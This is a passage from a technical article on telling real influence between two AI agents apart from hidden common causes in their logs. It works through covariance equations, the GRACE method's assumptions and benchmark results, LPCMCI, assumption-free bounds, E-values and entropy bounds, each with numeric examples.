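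Elvira describes another correction for systems with many recorded series. This method splits the matrix of regression coefficients into a sparse part, for direct links, and a low-rank part, for the effects of a few shared hidden factors. With two agents the split is ambiguous, because a matrix with a single nonzero coefficient is both sparse and low-rank.

### Using the timing of the hidden cause

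Hochsprung, Runge and Gerhardus (2025), in *Using Time Structure to Estimate Causal Effects*, also assume a linear system but do not need non-Gaussian noise or extra recorded series. The analyst must know which variables, hidden ones included, affect which others and after how many steps, and no recorded series may affect a hidden one. She then solves linear equations in the covariances, which may involve values recorded after the outcome.

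A simple case shows how this works. Take a hidden driver Z with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 from step to step. Both agents react to it after one step, with unit noise, and the target also responds to the source's previous value with strength c:

- Aₜ = Zₜ₋₁ + eₜ
- Bₜ = cAₜ₋₁ + Zₜ₋₁ + fₜ

The source's current value contains the same value of the driver as Bₜ, so it can stand in for the driver. Write v for the target's response to the driver relative to the source's. The covariances then satisfy

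cov(Bₜ, Aₜ₋₁) = c var(Aₜ₋₁) + v cov(Aₜ, Aₜ₋₁)

cov(Bₜ, Aₜ₋₂) = c cov(Aₜ₋₁, Aₜ₋₂) + v cov(Aₜ, Aₜ₋₂)

If the true value of c is 0.5, the log gives 1.9 = 2c + 0.9v and 1.26 = 0.9c + 0.81v. The only solution is c = 0.5 and v = 1. Regressing the target's value on the source's previous value alone would give 0.95, almost twice the true effect.

A wrong assumption about the structure can bias the estimate more than the original confounding does. Suppose c is zero and the source's own noise also persists, with a correlation of 0.5 from one step to the next. An analyst who assumes that this noise is independent from step to step will solve 0.9 = 2c + 1.4v and 0.81 = 1.4c + 1.06v and get c = −1.125, while simple regression would have given 0.45. An AI agent's private notes could easily cause this kind of persistence.

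### Differences between environments

Operators often run the same agents in several settings, such as different customers' deployments. It is tempting to treat a dependence that stays the same everywhere as causal. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Granger Causality under Latent Confounding via Intervention-Induced Heterogeneity*, point out that a false link is just as stable if the hidden cause acts in the same way everywhere. For each pair of series, the regression coefficient in environment k is

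real influence + bias from the hidden cause + change specific to environment k

If nothing changes across environments, the first two terms always appear as the same sum, and an intervention can separate them but more environments will not. Suppose two links each have a coefficient of 0.5 in five deployments, and in one deployment a developer tells the target to ignore the source. A real link's coefficient will shrink there, while a false link's will stay at 0.5.

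Zhang and colleagues' method, GRACE, looks for such changes without being told where they occurred. It fits a shared set of links, a few deviations for each environment, and a hidden component that absorbs common causes. Their theorem covers linear systems and requires four things:

- The bias from the hidden cause is the same in every environment.
- Interventions change only links that really exist.
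- An intervention affects the link in at least one environment but fewer than half of them.
- With N environments, q of them affected, each change is larger than λN/(N − q), where λ is the threshold below which the method treats deviations as zero.

Under these conditions, GRACE finds exactly the environments where the link changed, and any change it finds proves that the link is real.

The researchers tested this on simulated data with five recorded series and one hidden series that drove two of them. The data covered three environments, one of which had an intervention. The table compares GRACE with three other methods. AUROC is the probability that a real link scores higher than an absent one. AUPRC combines the share of reported links that are real with the share of real links found. A perfect score on either measure is 1.

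| Method | AUROC, linear | AUPRC, linear | AUROC, nonlinear | AUPRC, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Granger causality | 0.67 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| LPCMCI | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| eSRU, a neural-network method | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GRACE | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

GRACE scored perfectly on a small benchmark built from its own model, which shows that the method works when its assumptions hold. On data from a simulated chemical plant, where the researchers had hidden a common cause, its AUPRC was 0.44 and the next best method's was 0.41.

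In further simulations with five environments, the researchers cut one true coefficient from 0.5 to 0.05 in some of them. GRACE's estimate of the shared value was 0.49 with one changed environment, 0.36 with two and 0.07 with three. The estimate of 0.36 is well below 0.5, although Zhang and colleagues describe the estimates as close to the true value for up to two changed environments. When the recorded series affected the hidden one with a strength of 0.3, AUPRC fell to 0.32.

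GRACE also cannot certify a real link that no intervention changed. Under strong confounding, the changed link varied by 0.263 between environments, well above the noise level of 0.127. A real link that nobody had changed varied by 0.057, within the 0.025 to 0.081 range of the false links.

Stable bias is the assumption least likely to hold for agents. In the Gaussian example, suppose one deployment runs the source at a higher temperature, which raises its noise variance from 1 to 4. The false coefficient falls from 0.5 to 0.2, although the hidden driver's effect has not changed. Under GRACE's rule, this change would count as proof of a real link if it exceeded the threshold.

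### What LPCMCI can mark

LPCMCI supports a more modest claim than these methods do, because it can mark a possible hidden common cause without recovering it. It uses conditional independence tests to determine which links are possible.

With only the source and target in the log, LPCMCI can use time order to rule out an effect of the target's next action on the source's earlier one. It cannot determine whether the source influenced the target, a hidden cause influenced both agents, or both of these happened, so it leaves the source end of the arrow undetermined.

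Another recorded variable can settle whether the source influences the target or a hidden common cause links them. Suppose the log includes a random setting that affects the source's action, and the target's action is independent of that setting but becomes dependent on it when the analyst conditions on the source's action. The source's action must then be a collider, so LPCMCI can rule out the source's influence on the target and mark the link as the result of a hidden common cause.

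LPCMCI does not estimate the size of any influence, and it assumes that effects do not cancel exactly. When the target avoids the source's action, the effects do cancel, so the two logged actions are independent and LPCMCI will report no link despite an influence of −0.40.

### Bounds with no assumption about the hidden cause

Shalizi and Thomas proposed that future research instead try to find the range of influences compatible with the data. If that range excluded zero, similarity alone could not explain the association. This is hard because, as they showed, homophily alone can produce any standardised regression coefficient in a linear Gaussian model of their network.

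For two possible actions, the range without assumptions is easy to calculate. In the hidden-bit example, the source played 1 on half the steps, and the target then played 1 on 82% of them, or 41% of all steps. On the other half, nobody knows what the target would have done if the source had played 1. It might never have played 1, or it might always have done so. The same reasoning applies to the source playing 0:

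- P(B = 1 | do(A = 1)) is between 0.41 and 0.91.
- P(B = 1 | do(A = 0)) is between 0.09 and 0.59.

The influence is therefore between 0.41 − 0.59 = −0.18 and 0.91 − 0.09 = 0.82. The lower limit is minus the share of steps on which the agents disagreed, and the upper limit is the share on which they agreed. The range is always 1 wide and always includes zero, so a log of two binary actions can never establish influence by itself.

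The range narrows if the analyst assumes that the hidden cause pushes both agents towards the same action, as a shared instruction probably would. The confounding then inflates the logged difference, so the true influence is at most 0.64. In the version where the target avoids the source's action, the logged difference is zero, so under the same assumption the influence cannot be positive.

### How strong the hidden cause would have to be

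Epidemiologists often report an E-value, which is the smallest strength a hidden cause would need to explain away a result. Strength is measured by two probability ratios. The first, r, compares how common the hidden state is after each of the two source actions, and the second, s, compares how often the target plays 1 with and without the hidden state. Confounding can produce an apparent ratio of at most rs/(r + s − 1).

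In the hidden-bit log, the target is 0.82/0.18 = 4.6 times as likely to play 1 after the source plays 1. The E-value for a ratio R is

R + √(R(R − 1)) = 4.6 + 4.0 = 8.6

A hidden cause with both ratios below 8.6 therefore could not explain the whole association. The actual bit has a ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9 with each agent, so it could produce an apparent ratio of up to 9 × 9/17 = 4.8, which is enough to explain all of it.

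An E-value of 8.6 is much less reassuring for agents than it would be in most medical studies. Few unmeasured causes of disease are that strong, but two programs that follow the same instruction 99% of the time each have a risk ratio of 99 with it, and an operator has no reason to consider that unusual.

### How much information the hidden cause would have to carry

Information theory gives a bound for actions with any number of options. Write h for the target's logged past and Z for all the hidden state that affects both agents. The information that the source's action A gives about B and Z together can be split in two ways:

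I(A; B | h) + I(A; Z | B, h) = I(A; Z | h) + I(A; B | Z, h)

If the source has no influence and Z accounts for the whole dependence between the agents, the last term is zero. The second term on the left cannot be negative, so

I(A; B | h) ≤ I(A; Z | h) ≤ H(Z)

If the measured information exceeds the entropy of the hidden common cause Z, the source must have influenced the target. The excess is a lower bound on I(A; B | Z, h), the information that would remain if the log included Z.

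In the coding example, the source named one of eight equally likely modules and the target named the same one, which gives 3 bits. If the log is missing only a yes-or-no priority setting, that setting can account for at most 1 bit, so at least 2 bits reflect influence. If the log is missing a bug report, the report can account for all 3 bits.

Language-model agents usually read far more than this from shared sources. A page of text can have hundreds of bits of entropy, and even a shared 32-bit random seed can have 32 bits, so the bound is useful only when the system's design limits what could be missing from the log. Information estimates computed from counts also tend to be too high when the log is short, so the analyst should compare the entropy with the lower end of the estimate's confidence interval.

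The bound can be tightened. The two actions in the hidden-bit log have 0.32 bits of mutual information, but a hidden cause needs at least 0.96 bits of entropy to produce their dependence. This minimum is called the common entropy of the two actions. The original hidden bit has 1 bit of entropy, just above the minimum.

Common entropy can therefore establish influence where the simpler bound cannot. Suppose the analyst knows that the only unlogged input was a maintenance flag that was on for 10% of steps. The flag's entropy is 0.47 bits, which is above the simpler bound of 0.32 but below the common entropy of 0.96, so the flag cannot account for the logged dependence. For a yes-or-no flag, the limit can also be stated as a difference in probabilities. If each agent plays 1 half the time and the flag is on for a fraction w of steps, with w at most one half, the flag can produce a logged difference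 of at most w/(1 − w). With w = 0.1, the limit is 0.11, compared with an observed difference of 0.64.
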